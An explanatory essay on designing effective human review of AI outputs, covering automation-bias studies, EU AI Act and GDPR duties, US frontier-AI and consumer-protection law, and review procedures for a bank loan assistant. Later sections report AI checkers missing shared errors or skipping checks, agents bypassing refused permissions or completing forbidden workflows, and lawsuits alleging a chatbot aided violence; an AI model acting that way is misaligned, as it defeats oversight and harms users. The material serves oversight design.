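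Trials in real clinics could settle this, but they need to measure what clinicians do when the model is wrong. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, specialists received a language model's assessment before they saw the patient, and their notes were practically indistinguishable from those of specialists who hadn't received one. This is evidence that they weren't copying the model, but it doesn't show whether they checked the assessment carefully or ignored it, or what they did when it was wrong.

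How easy an answer is to check also matters. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations make people rely on AI too much in some settings, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A reviewer can easily look up whether a court case exists, but to check the assistant's prediction of whether the electrician will repay a loan over five years, the reviewer has to make their own prediction. Design can also help. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), doctors who saw accuracy warnings beside an AI's advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

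The evidence therefore supports review most strongly where the reviewer has information that the AI lacked or got wrong, can do the task well unaided, and can check the answer without redoing all the work. Freedom to override the AI probably matters too, but the main evidence for this is from Allegheny County, where nobody varied it independently of the other conditions. The bank can give its officers the accounts and the authority to override immediately. Keeping them able to assess a loan unaided is harder, because they would have to keep deciding some applications without the assistant, which the bank bought to save them that work.

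## What the law requires of human oversight and of public promises

Some laws require a competent person to oversee certain AI systems, whatever the company has promised, so a bank that won't pay for good review may still have to provide it. Other laws let companies choose what to promise but penalise them for breaking or misrepresenting those promises.

In the rest of this example, the bank is in the EU and the electrician trades under his own name. If he borrowed through a limited company, the loan would mostly fall outside the EU rules below, which protect individuals.

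### The overseer's powers under the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it. If the bank bought its assistant from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

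Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it misbehaves;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
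- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The loan officer would therefore need to know, for example, that the assistant is less reliable for people with seasonal income. A screen that let her approve a refusal but not reject it would break the rule.

However, Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to check each output, so it sets no minimum for the review share *r* or the detection rate *d*. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. For a loan assistant, Article 14 alone might allow the bank to send refusals that no employee had read, if a competent person monitored the system and could stop it.

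As the deployer, the bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This rules out much of what makes a review nominal. The article doesn't mention time, but a bank would find it hard to show that reviewers given forty seconds per file have the necessary support.

The bank must also keep the system's automatic logs, normally for at least six months, which could help an investigator reconstruct a case. If the bank has reason to think the assistant endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the assistant and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them, so the electrician would at least learn that the assistant exists. The one concession to banks is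 that following the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as monitoring the system.

### When these duties begin

Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the wording of either article. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That is a fair reason, since a provider can't easily prove that people can "effectively" oversee its system without an agreed test.

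Many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A bank that introduced its assistant in November 2027 and never redesigned it might never have to comply with Article 14 or 26.

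This could discourage improvement. Suppose the bank learns in 2028 that the assistant misreads seasonal income. If retraining counts as a significant change, fixing the fault would trigger all the high-risk duties, while ignoring it would not. It is unclear how regulators will treat retraining.

The same amendments softened a duty that already applied to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can also limit requirements, including those in Article 14, where other product law protects people equally well.

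### Who has to deal with automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly. Only the provider has an explicit duty to help overseers stay aware of it, but it occurs at the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. The firm that sold the bank its assistant can redesign the screen and add a warning to the manual, but it can't give the loan officer fewer files. Article 26 binds the bank but doesn't mention automation bias.

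Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the duty into Article 26 anyway, because someone who doesn't know about automation bias is hardly competent to oversee an AI system. This is plausible, but the bank's lawyers would reply that the legislators named the bias in one article and presumably left it out of the other on purpose.

Even providers only have a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect some to do no more than add a notice. A notice may not achieve much, since bad advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore have courts rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14 and ask whether the provider's measures reduce the bias. But a provider might also protect itself by designing a system that encourages people to override it too often, leaving the deployer and its customers to bear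 the consequences of the extra mistakes.

A breach could lead to a large fine, but proving one would be difficult. If the officer approved the decision to refuse the electrician, she may have deferred to the assistant, or she may have read his accounts and judged him a bad risk herself, and one decision can't show which. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions.

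People may also disagree about the right answer. In an example they discuss, a recruitment tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, which narrowly fails the 80% test its provider has adopted. A human overseer could still reasonably judge the selection fair, especially as selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. It is hard to call it automation bias if the overseer lets the result stand.

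Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a provider can avoid Article 14 by deciding for itself that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. That is a poor reason, because automation bias may lead people to follow a system that is only meant to support them. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so an assistant that evaluates applicants' finances would probably not qualify.

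In 2025, they thought the Act was unlikely to change soon and suggested that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The EU amended the Act a year later without changing Article 14, so the standards, which the EU is waiting for, are still the best place to refer to that research.

### Why a token human doesn't satisfy the GDPR

Data protection law already limits what the bank can do. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation generally may not make a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it would change someone's legal position or affect them about as seriously. The regulation gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application, which the EU's Court of Justice quoted in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

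A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If an officer at the bank approves two hundred refusals with one click, the refusals are still based "solely" on automated processing, and Article 22 applies to all of them.

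The Court of Justice dealt with a less obvious case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only its customers made decisions.

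The German court that referred the case saw that this argument would leave OQ with no way to get an explanation of the score. If the lender alone made a decision, the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice agreed that this would leave a gap. The National Law Review reports that the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender.

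Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR counts as automated decisions. On their reading, this could happen even when a bank officer has real power to decide otherwise, if the machine's output is decisive in practice.

That reading is hard to apply to a very accurate assistant. If the assistant is right 199 times out of 200, both careful and careless officers will agree with it nearly every time, so frequent agreement alone can't sensibly make a careful officer's decisions count as automated. The SCHUFA case also involved two companies, so one could say that the other held the explanation, but a bank that runs its own assistant can't say that. Courts may eventually ask whether the officer looked at independent evidence that could have changed the result.

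Even if Article 22 applies, the bank may be able to keep automating its decisions by arguing that automation is necessary for the loan contract and offering human intervention to anyone who asks. But most people probably won't ask. If 12% of wrongly refused applicants did, roughly the appeal rate among Medicare Advantage patients, and reviewers caught 60% of the mistakes in their cases, the bank would correct only about 7% of its wrongful refusals. The electrician would do better if an officer read his file before the bank sent the letter.

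The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Parliament and member states were still negotiating them after the AI Act's amendments became law.

### California's rule on medical denials

California has a narrower and stricter rule for health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions.

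The law also specifies what the clinician must consider, including the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so signing a denial without considering them isn't enough. If Cigna's doctors did deny claims at one per second, as the lawsuit against it alleges, they couldn't have met this standard for any denial based on medical necessity.

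In effect, California sets *r* at 100% for denials of care, the kind of output that hurts patients. It lets software approve care without a clinician, which makes sense because an insurer loses its own money when it pays for unnecessary care and so has a strong incentive to catch such mistakes. Nobody at the insurer has the same incentive to find wrongful denials.

The law also forbids insurers from using a tool that bases its determination only on data about groups of patients. This seems aimed at tools like nH Predict, but that tool became notorious in Medicare Advantage, where federal law overrides much state regulation, as it did for five of the claims against UnitedHealth. California's rule therefore probably wouldn't protect those patients. It also doesn't require reviewers to catch any particular share of a tool's errors. A clinician can consider everything on the list and still defer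 to the software, and the file might look complete and show no sign of this.

### Safety frameworks that bind their authors

American states require frontier AI developers to publish their own rules and penalise them for breaking those rules, rather than telling them how to oversee their models.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a sufficiently large model must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has complied, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

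SB 53 legally requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The promises AI companies made to the White House created no such duty, and most of those companies published nothing about how they protected their model weights. Under SB 53, the framework must cover that subject, although the company may withhold details that would endanger security.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires developers to give reasons, which is one of the four tests for a fair revision, but it doesn't require advance notice or an independent approver. A developer could still loosen a rule shortly before it would have stopped a launch.

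New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law covers developers above the same revenue threshold, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. The audits matter because a developer's framework is little more than a statement of intent if only the developer can check whether it is followed. Until the audits begin, an attorney general who suspects a breach will depend largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and investigations.

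These laws deal only with catastrophic risks, which California defines roughly as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. They would not cover a broken promise about fairness to loan applicants. The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales, and delaying a major model by a week could easily cost more. The damage to a company's reputation from a public finding that it broke its own safety rules may matter more than the fine.

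### Telling customers that a product is safe

Consumer-protection law is much broader and covers almost any company that misleads its customers. A state doesn't need a special AI law to argue that a company advertised a product as safe when it wasn't.

Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot in early 2026, suing the company behind Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The central allegation, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), is that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some plan killings. By mid-June, a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law that it took their concerns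 seriously and was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight separate state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI was "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans". The lawsuits rely on state consumer-protection laws (*States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, AsiaOne, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

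OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. It said that "no system can be perfect", that it would keep adding protections with experts' help, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

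The reply has some merit, because a chatbot with a vast number of users will produce some terrible answers even if its developer is careful, and a few such answers don't prove carelessness. But a claim of deception depends on what OpenAI told people about the risk as well as on how hard it tried to reduce it, since a company can work hard on safety and still knowingly overstate how safe its product is.

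The states will probably have to identify particular statements that misled people. American courts often dismiss claims based on vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable customer relies on it. "We care deeply about safety" would be much harder to attack than "ChatGPT will not give a child instructions for suicide," which a single chat log could disprove. This is much the same as the distinction between a value and a commitment, and it gives companies a reason to state values instead of making commitments.

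The penalties could be far larger than under the frontier laws. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Levy (2026) notes that the October lawsuits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, so OpenAI has reason to take the threat seriously. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and only eight have joined this round, seven of them Republicans.

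### Will companies simply promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise but not for staying silent, its lawyers will advise against making promises. The bank would replace "a loan officer approves every refusal" with "we value human judgement", and critics would have no specific claim left to check.

Some of this silence would help customers. Suppose a promise is worth $1 million to a company in goodwill, and breaking it brings a $20 million penalty half the time. A company with a 5% chance of breaking the promise expects to lose $500,000 in penalties, so it makes the promise. A company with an 80% chance expects to lose $8 million, so it doesn't. Customers then hear fewer promises but can rely more on the ones they hear.

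A careful company may not know whether it can keep a promise. If its chance of failure is 20%, it expects to lose $2 million, so it also stays silent. This uncertainty is most likely where the technology is new and the tests are ambiguous, as they were for Anthropic's promise to pause. Liability could therefore discourage sincere promises about the risks outsiders most need to know about.

The evidence for this objection is mixed so far. In 2025, before SB 53 applied, Google dropped its weapons pledge, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their safety pledges conditional on what competitors do. Companies evidently retreat from promises even without legal pressure to do so. But Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is roughly what we would expect if the objection is right, since a company with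 two documents can put its bolder promises in the one that is harder to enforce. The separation isn't complete, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer claims elsewhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The US Federal Trade Commission began suing companies for breaking their own privacy policies in the late 1990s. Companies kept publishing the policies, partly because California began requiring them in 2004 for commercial websites that collect personal information, but many policies became long and vague. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how the commission gradually moved beyond explicit promises and looked at what consumers could reasonably expect. A company could then be liable for a misleading overall impression, even if each sentence in its policy was true.

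Promising less therefore gives a company only partial protection. A company can deceive customers by leaving out a serious risk it knows about, and many states also prohibit unfair practices that involve no deception. Florida's complaint includes claims of negligence and strict liability, which don't depend on what OpenAI advertised. The Munich court likewise held Google liable for statements in its AI Overviews, not for a promise about their accuracy. Bloomberg Law reported in May that some chatbot companies had begun to change their practices as well as their policies in case states investigated them, which suggests they didn't expect promising less to be enough.

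Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to stay silent by requiring companies to address particular subjects, as SB 53 does. A developer can still write a weak framework, but customers and journalists can see it and compare it with a competitor's. If few companies would dare to make a promise voluntarily, lawmakers may need to make it a legal duty. If the bank dropped its promise that an officer approves every refusal, the electrician could no longer accuse it of breaking its word, but he would still have his rights under Article 22.

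## How to design output review that catches errors

A right to human intervention helps the electrician only if the person who intervenes can spot the mistake. The bank could organise its output review like this:

1. Sort outputs by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the bank could undo it.
2. Have an officer review every output in the gravest group.
3. Send officers the other outputs that are most likely to be wrong, plus a random sample of the rest.
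4. Have the officer judge each case from the underlying documents before seeing the assistant's answer.
5. Give officers a minimum time for each case, and protect them when they disagree with the assistant.
6. Report repeated faults to whoever is responsible for the principle they breach, and check that the faults stop.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole. Randomised experiments support some steps, while others rest on argument or on practice in other industries.

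### Choosing what to check

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes rules for how far AI systems in software security should act alone, and treats reversibility as the most important criterion. The bank can apologise the next day if the assistant sends a badly worded reminder, but the electrician may lose a job for good if the assistant wrongly refuses him, so refusals belong in the most serious group. The paper reports no experiment, so the case for sorting outputs this way rests on argument, though the argument is fairly strong.

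A grave output isn't necessarily likely to be wrong. Suppose the invented company from earlier, whose AI produces a million outputs a year, 5,000 of them faulty, and whose staff check 20,000, has 4,000 grave outputs with the usual error rate. Those 4,000 contain about 20 faults, and reviewers who catch 60% of them will find 12 in 200 hours of work. That is too few to justify the time unless each of those faults would do serious harm.

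To catch more faults, the company has to predict which outputs contain them. It can use a risk filter, which is a rule or model that picks out outputs likely to be faulty, such as those with low confidence scores. If staff review 20,000 outputs chosen at random, those outputs contain 100 faults and staff catch 60. Suppose instead that they review the 4,000 grave outputs and 16,000 chosen by a filter, and that these 20,000 contain 60% of all faults. That is 3,000 faults, of which staff catch 1,800 in the same 1,000 hours.

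This filter is very good, since faults are 30 times as common among the checked outputs as they are overall, but one half as good would still let reviewers catch 900 faults. A filter also makes reviewers' work easier. They find a fault in about one in seven outputs instead of one in 200, so they have less reason to stop looking.

### What the filter misses

The filter leaves 2,000 faults among the 980,000 outputs that nobody reads. Suppose half of them come from one mistake, in which the assistant misreads seasonal income with complete confidence. A filter that flags low-confidence outputs will never catch these cases. If the company retrains the filter on the faults its reviewers have found, it will get better at finding those kinds of fault but will still miss this one.

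The company should therefore use some of its checks on a random sample of the outputs the filter did not select. Moving 2,000 checks to this sample would lose at most about 220 catches and gain two or three, but it would give reviewers a 70% chance each year of finding at least one case of misread seasonal income, when before they had none. If someone then fixes the cause, all 1,000 cases stop.

A sample of this size can reveal a problem but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If reviewers found three faults, the unread outputs could contain anywhere from about 500 to 7,000. The company could narrow the range by having two people read each sampled file and by combining several years' results.

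The EDPS also warns that reviewers usually see a sampled decision only after it has taken effect. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people. In its 2026 checklist, the EDPS gives 10% of logged decisions as an example sampling rate and asks that samples include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For the invented company, 10% would mean 100,000 checks, five times as many as it does now.

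### Judging before seeing the answer

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence for having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 invented classroom situations. One group recorded a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. The recommendation was misleading half the time, and in those cases the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that judged first. When the recommendation was sound, that group did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance.

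Other experiments found no overall benefit. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants agreed with the AI less often when its advice came later or only on request, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, because they also agreed with it less often when it was right.

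In a trial with 70 doctors, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three methods of making them think harder did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

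Judging first should help most where the AI is often wrong, which may explain some of the apparent conflict between these results. Suppose judging first raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% but leads reviewers to spoil an extra 1% of correct outputs. Among 20,000 outputs chosen at random, reviewers would catch 20 more faults and introduce 199 new ones. Among the 20,000 that include the filter's choices, they would catch 600 more and introduce 170.

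The bank should therefore start with the files its filter flags. For outputs that have serious consequences but are rarely wrong, judging first is worthwhile only if wrongly upholding a refusal does far more harm than wrongly overturning one. Either way, a second officer can review each disagreement before the bank overturns a refusal.

### Evidence, time and disagreement

The officer needs to see the electrician's bank statements as well as the assistant's account of them. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their treatment choices less accurate.

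Reviewers need to know what to look for, as well as have access to the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. The loan officer's screen should make the decisive comparison easy, for example by showing three years of monthly income side by side.

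A minimum time per file has the weakest support of any step. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, but no experiment seems to have tested a minimum, and an officer can just wait for the timer to run out. A limit on files per shift, which is also in the EDPS's checklist, is probably better because it removes the reason to hurry. Shorter sessions may help too. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a blog post by behavioralengineer, cites research in which people monitoring for rare signals got measurably worse within about 15 minutes.

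Officers also need to know that they can disagree safely. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much help jobseekers should get. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, also reported by the EDPS, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. Telling loan officers that they may disagree won't make them defend the electrician if they think the bank would rather refuse him.

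The bank can protect officers who disagree with the model without rewarding them for disagreeing. behavioralengineer cites a study of bail decisions in which most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, while a smaller group did better. The post also describes an experiment in which pairs of people monitoring a machine caught fewer of its failures than people working alone, perhaps because each relied on the other. If the bank assigns two officers to a difficult case, they should judge it separately, and the bank should score each officer's judgments.

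### Sending faults back

If officers correct the same mistake every week and nobody fixes the assistant, the bank keeps paying for the same work. Someone has to collect the corrections, find the cause and report it to the person responsible for the commitment "We treat every customer fairly", who can demand a change from the lending department.

Few companies seem to have a systematic process for feeding lessons back into their AI governance. AAA-ICDR's *The AI Governance Gap* reports a survey of 500 senior leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $100 million. In it, 87% said their organisation had formal AI principles or policies, but only 28% said it had such a process. Because the leaders were describing their own organisations, the true figures may well be lower.

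A fix also needs a test that would fail if the fault returned. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), a developer recreated past failures to see whether the checks would detect them. Some backup checks had confirmed that the backup steps ran, but not that they produced a usable backup. The bank could make the same mistake by recording that it had retrained the assistant without running the electrician's file through it again.

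This is a single case, and there seems to be no controlled evidence on how much feedback reduces faults in AI outputs. There is still a strong argument for feedback, because one fix can prevent more faults than a year of individual corrections.

### Is the review real?

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the detection rate. The bank puts files with known mistakes into the officers' queue, counts how many they catch, and removes the files before any letters go out.

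Airports have long done something similar. Their X-ray machines project stored images of weapons onto pictures of real luggage, and at many airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of them. But 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to recognise the fakes, which would improve their scores without making them better at finding weapons.

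Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI developers have tested their automated monitors with planted failures but, as far as is publicly known, have not tested the people who check what the monitors flag. They add that such tests of reviewers would probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

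With 400 planted errors, the bank could measure its detection rate to within about five percentage points, which would take 20 hours of officers' time. But it could inflate that rate by planting only typing errors, which people caught far more often than misread rules in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. To prevent this, someone outside the lending department should choose the errors and model them on faults from real files.

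Three other measures are cheaper, but people can game them too:

| Measure | What to look for | How to game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | About 9% across the 20,000 checks, where 15% of outputs are wrong and officers catch 60% | Overturn harmless details, or a few files at random | Have a second officer judge a sample of overrides |
| Time per case | Enough time to read the documents | Leave the file open and do something else | Log which documents the officer opened |
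| Changes made as a result | Retrained models, new rules, reopened cases | Count trivial changes, such as a reworded warning | Check whether the fault recurs in the next random sample |

According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure can't show whether officers deferred to the system too much unless we also know how often the system was wrong.

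*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), proposes testing reviewers by "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives them deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. The aim is presumably to see whether they keep to a sound judgement under pressure.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording, for random subsets of AI outputs, whether a person reviewed them and when any defect was found. If customers keep finding mistakes in outputs that officers approved, the review isn't working, even if the other figures look good. The record of mistakes customers find is harder to game than those figures, though a bank could still improve it by making it difficult to complain.

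### Letting AI screen the outputs

A second AI model could be the risk filter, reading all million outputs and passing the suspicious ones to people. Frontier developers already monitor their own AI agents this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Reviewers therefore see almost only what other AI systems have selected.

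An AI checker can miss errors because it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

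Using a checker from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same statements. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false statements that two models accept, and *c* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *c* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

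Suppose one model accepts 10% of false statements and a second model, used as a checker, accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%. In one set of tests, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across different families. At those rates, both models would accept 2.9% of false statements if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they came from different ones. Halving the checker's error rate would lower the same-family figure to 1.9%, so a more accurate checker can help more than one from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made little consistent difference to how many false statements both accepted.

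For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. That figure would be much lower in most workplaces, because half of the test statements were false. The test also covered only open-weight models, which are less accurate than the best current models.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten research papers. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, so combining them helped. But the models hadn't made those errors in their own work. A model may be good at finding planted errors and still miss the errors that similar models tend to make.

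To reveal this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the model's own faults by its miss rate on faults planted independently. If the bank's checker misses 20% of planted faults but 50% of the assistant's real ones, the ratio is 2.5. If the bank tested only with planted faults, it would think its checker caught 80% of the assistant's faults when it caught half. To find enough real faults for this test, the bank needs people to read a random sample of the assistant's outputs.

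An AI checker may also skip the check entirely. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up the figures in drafts written by another AI. It caught every planted defect when it looked, but in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, depending on the error rate and costs given in its instructions. The bank should log what its checker looked up, as it would for an officer.

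The checker should flag outputs and leave the corrections to someone else. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that AI judges miss defects when they can't see the relevant evidence, and that automatically acting on their reports can make outputs worse. An ordinary program is usually a better choice for checks it can do, because it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. A program could have looked up Deloitte's references, and one could add up the electrician's income over three years.

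### Is review too slow for agents?

AI agents can take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, some of which are damaging or irreversible. Monitoring doesn't fully solve this. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

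Asking for approval at every step works poorly because people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative could be hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

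A person can instead approve the agent's plan once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this design, which the coding agent Devin uses along with a second check on the finished code. However, an agent can depart from its plan or combine harmless steps into a harmful result. For example, a bank's agent with permission to read accounts, write summaries and send emails could email a customer's finances to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that show the user's original restriction, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and the evidence for that effect.

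Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on anyone's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. The bank's agent could be given access to read accounts but no way to email anyone outside the bank. Such limits need testing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that an agent may find another way to do something the user has refused to allow, or may stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task.

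Making actions reversible can give people more time to review them. Suppose the bank's agent has two seconds to decide whether to block a card payment that looks fraudulent. If each block expires after an hour unless an officer confirms it, a mistaken block makes the electrician buy his cable an hour late. Ghanem would let machines take reversible actions like this within fixed limits, while people audit a sample and can halt the system. He predicts that this catches more errors than having people approve every action at high volume, but presents it as a hypothesis to test.

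None of these replies works for an action that is fast, serious and irreversible. The bank shouldn't give an agent such an action unless it has another check it can trust. It should also ask whether the action has to be fast. A loan refusal can wait until morning, even if the assistant can write it in two seconds.

### Is review too expensive?

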